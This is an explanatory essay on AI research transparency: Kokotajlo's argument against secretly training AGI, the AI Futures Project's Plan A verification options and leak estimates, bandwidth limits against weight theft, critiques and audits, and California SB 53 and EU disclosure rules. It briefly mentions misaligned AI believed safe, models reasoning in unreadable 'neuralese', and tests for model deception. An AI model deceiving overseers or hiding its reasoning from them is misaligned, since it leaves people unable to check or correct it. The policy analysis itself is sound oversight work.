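Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. He used to think openness would make AI more dangerous by intensifying the race. He explained why he had changed his mind in April 2025, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task.

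Kokotajlo guessed that laboratories typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected the first company with AGI to keep it secret for longer and use it to build more powerful systems in the meantime. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Officials would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them could leak information. He thought the most likely result was a misaligned AI that its makers believed to be safe. If the AI was in fact safe, those few people would have unprecedented power.

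He answered his old worry by arguing that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected China's government to find out what was happening, just as the Soviet Union learned of the atomic bomb project while Congress did not.

He proposed that once models reached certain scores, companies should:

- publish how capable their best internal models are
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to those models
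- publish a safety case, the argument for why the models do not endanger the public
- let employees criticise the safety case without asking permission.

Kokotajlo thought this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the study of safety cases and models. The proposal doesn't require companies to publish their training methods or weights. It is mostly about making capabilities and risk findings visible, so one could accept it along with much of what Aschenbrenner wanted.

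Readers reasonably objected that American companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union did, so Kokotajlo's reply about China does not cover them. News of a rival's internal results would help these companies choose which research to pursue and raise money for it, and they might distil any model that thousands of outsiders could use. The spread of GPT-3 after OpenAI publicised its abilities supports this objection. A defender of the proposal replied that people in the industry already largely know what their rivals are doing, and that the important question is whether a closer race would make American companies spend less on safety. Nobody has measured whether it would.

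### Plan A and its four options

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project went further with a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to regulate advanced AI together. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's writing, explains the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI capability together.

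Each country would need to see enough of the other's work to know that the other was keeping the agreement. The group compared four ways to arrange this and, for the first three, guessed how much progress in training methods would leak to secret projects.

| Option | Who learns the training methods | Estimated share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, almost immediately | 67% |
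| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a security boundary; others see reports with some details removed | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send information out | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale AI research stops | – |

The group recommends the first option. It considers bad regulation more dangerous than secret projects, and thinks outsiders who can see the research would help governments regulate well.

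### How to publish methods and guard weights

Under total research transparency, some data centres would only run approved models for customers, while all research and training would happen in others. In the research centres, one database would hold the weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details. No person, including the company's own researchers, could look inside it. A second database would hold everything else, such as code, instructions to models and the models' written reasoning.

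Anyone could request material from the second database, and anything that left the building would also go into a public archive. Members of the public could pay to run experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as the company's researchers. They could also ask an AI to search the records.

To stop anyone smuggling out the weights, the centre would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and auction the bandwidth. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte. Sending it would take less than 12 days using all the bandwidth, so the limit alone would not protect it. But a thief would have to buy the bandwidth and disguise the weights as ordinary research data in an archive that anyone could examine. With a thousandth of the bandwidth, the theft would take almost 32 years.

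### Where the leak estimates come from

The estimates depend on what form progress takes. A new network design or a better training algorithm is easy to describe, and a researcher can memorise it. Other advances are hard to take elsewhere, such as huge collections of training tasks, software designed around particular chips, and methods that work only with enormous computing power. This helps explain why the first figure is well below 100% even though nearly all the research is public.

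The largest increase, 33 percentage points, comes from letting researchers go home, because the group expects methods to leak mainly through them. Publishing almost everything adds only another 20 percentage points. If these estimates are about right, a government that is unwilling to confine its researchers gives up most of the secrecy it could have had.

The figures are easier to interpret as savings in computing power. If better methods halve the required computing power every eight months, the pace Ho and colleagues measured for 2012 to 2023, legal projects would need an eighth of the original amount after two years. If the percentages apply to the number of halvings, a secret project would need about a quarter of the original amount under total transparency, 38% under filtered transparency and 75% under algorithmic security.

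Plan A tries to make these leaks matter less by getting most of its progress from more computing power, which is harder to hide than an idea. The secret project in the scenario has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the start of 2029 the world has the equivalent of about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research. Even if the secret project obtained every method, it would have only about a two-hundredth of the computing power that the world uses for AI research.

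The group calls its percentages very rough and says it has no expertise in security. It would like security experts to make their own forecasts, especially of how quickly methods would leak. Timing could matter as much as the totals, because defenders have time to prepare when a method takes two years to reach a secret project instead of being public from the first day.

### Would publishing everything end the race for methods?

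Like Gan, the group argues that a company has less reason to look for risky discoveries if it must share them. One example is research into models that think in "neuralese" instead of readable text. Companies may pursue it today because they fear that a rival will. Under total transparency, each could see that the others were not trying, and would gain little by going first. If only government auditors could see the research, a company might still develop such a model and try to persuade the government that it was safe.

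Critics think the plan underestimates the advantage of going first. The company that makes a discovery understands it best and may be able to use it before anyone else. In the Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys, companies in most industries considered being first to sell a product better protection than a patent. But those companies could usually work in private until launch. Under total transparency, rivals could watch the experiments as they happened, so the advantage would probably be smaller, though still large enough to reward some racing.

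Another objection is that a newly published method might make open-weight models dangerously capable after people have already downloaded them, when nobody could recall them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give this worry some support, noting that methods applied after pretraining are often cheap, so a small team could use them to improve a public model without paying for a full training run. Plan A bans new advanced open-weight models, but that would not remove the old ones. Limiting research into such methods would help more, if the two governments could agree on which to limit.

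Total transparency is also hard to reverse, because a government cannot make published methods secret again. If it begins with filtered transparency, it can publish more later. This favours starting with the narrower policy when the evidence is as uncertain as it is here.

The group acknowledges that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them. A laboratory that tests whether its model deceives people can now keep a bad result private or share it with a few auditors. If it had to publish every result, it might not run the test. This danger is realistic, since former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said that concern about reputation affects what gets published. However, outsiders could run the same tests under this plan, so a company would gain little by avoiding them.

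### Support and doubts

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks total research transparency would make AI much easier to govern. Outsiders could follow up on anything that looked strange, whereas METR was limited to a questionnaire. Once people agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could check whether a company was using it. The rules would not have to close every loophole in advance, because researchers at rival companies would have the knowledge and the motive to point out violations.

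But Cotra doubts that full transparency will happen. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system based on outside auditing, and warns that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether we can trust powerful AI. METR does such auditing, so Cotra's preference for full transparency goes against the organisation's interest.

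*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI, but is uncertain about the plan's version. Its main criticism is that Plan A describes how the United States and China would see each other's research but gives no procedure for deciding what to ban. In the scenario, a dispute over a new kind of training ends with the two leaders bargaining and threatening each other. The essay also doubts that China would accept such an intrusive agreement, since China may not believe it is losing. Kokotajlo's group replied that seeing the research would be an improvement even if governments had to settle disputes case by case.

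In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the group asks whether an easier version, such as filtered transparency, could keep many of the benefits. It estimates that filtered transparency would also reduce leaks from 67% to 47%.

### Audits and sharing between companies

Filtered transparency is in effect a strict system of audits, and governments or companies could introduce parts of it without a treaty. METR's work at Anthropic shows that such auditors can learn a lot, though little of it may reach the public. An auditor that needs a company's permission is in a weak position to object, so a legal right of access would probably matter as much as the auditor's skill.

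Companies could also audit each other. Competitors understand the technology and have a strong incentive to report a rival's recklessness. They have much less incentive to report a danger that would lead to rules for the whole industry, and they could use what they learned to catch up. Independent academics would have neither problem, but a government would have to choose them well.

Voluntary sharing is easier to arrange. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. It apparently does not cover safety techniques, but the companies could extend it to those they want to keep from attackers, such as the details of a filter. Szilard's scheme for exchanging unpublished manuscripts was similar. But the extended agreement would leave out independent researchers and Chinese laboratories.

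*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on AI systems that companies use internally, suggests that companies could share information about those systems with governments in exchange for access to energy and help with security. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends more systematic collection of evidence on how far AI has automated AI research. Either approach could help a government learn how quickly a company's AI was advancing without the company's training methods being published.

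### What California and the European Union require

Two sets of rules already require some disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report serious safety incidents to the state.

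The law also partly addresses Kokotajlo's concern about secret systems. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public does not receive these summaries, so they inform a few officials but not the wider group of researchers he wanted to involve.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks for more information about training than SB 53 does, but most of that information stays private. Companies that sign must keep a record of a model's design, training process and data, which the EU's AI Office can request. Developers of the most capable models must also give the office a detailed report on risks and safeguards. The public gets a summary of the training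 data, which the AI Act itself requires, and in some cases a shortened version of the risk report.

The European code lets a company remove sensitive commercial information from what it publishes, and SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company could apply the trade-secret exemption to almost any unpublished training method, including a safety technique that gives it an advantage. But SB 53 requires the company to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore learn that something is missing, and investigators may later be able to check whether the reason was genuine.
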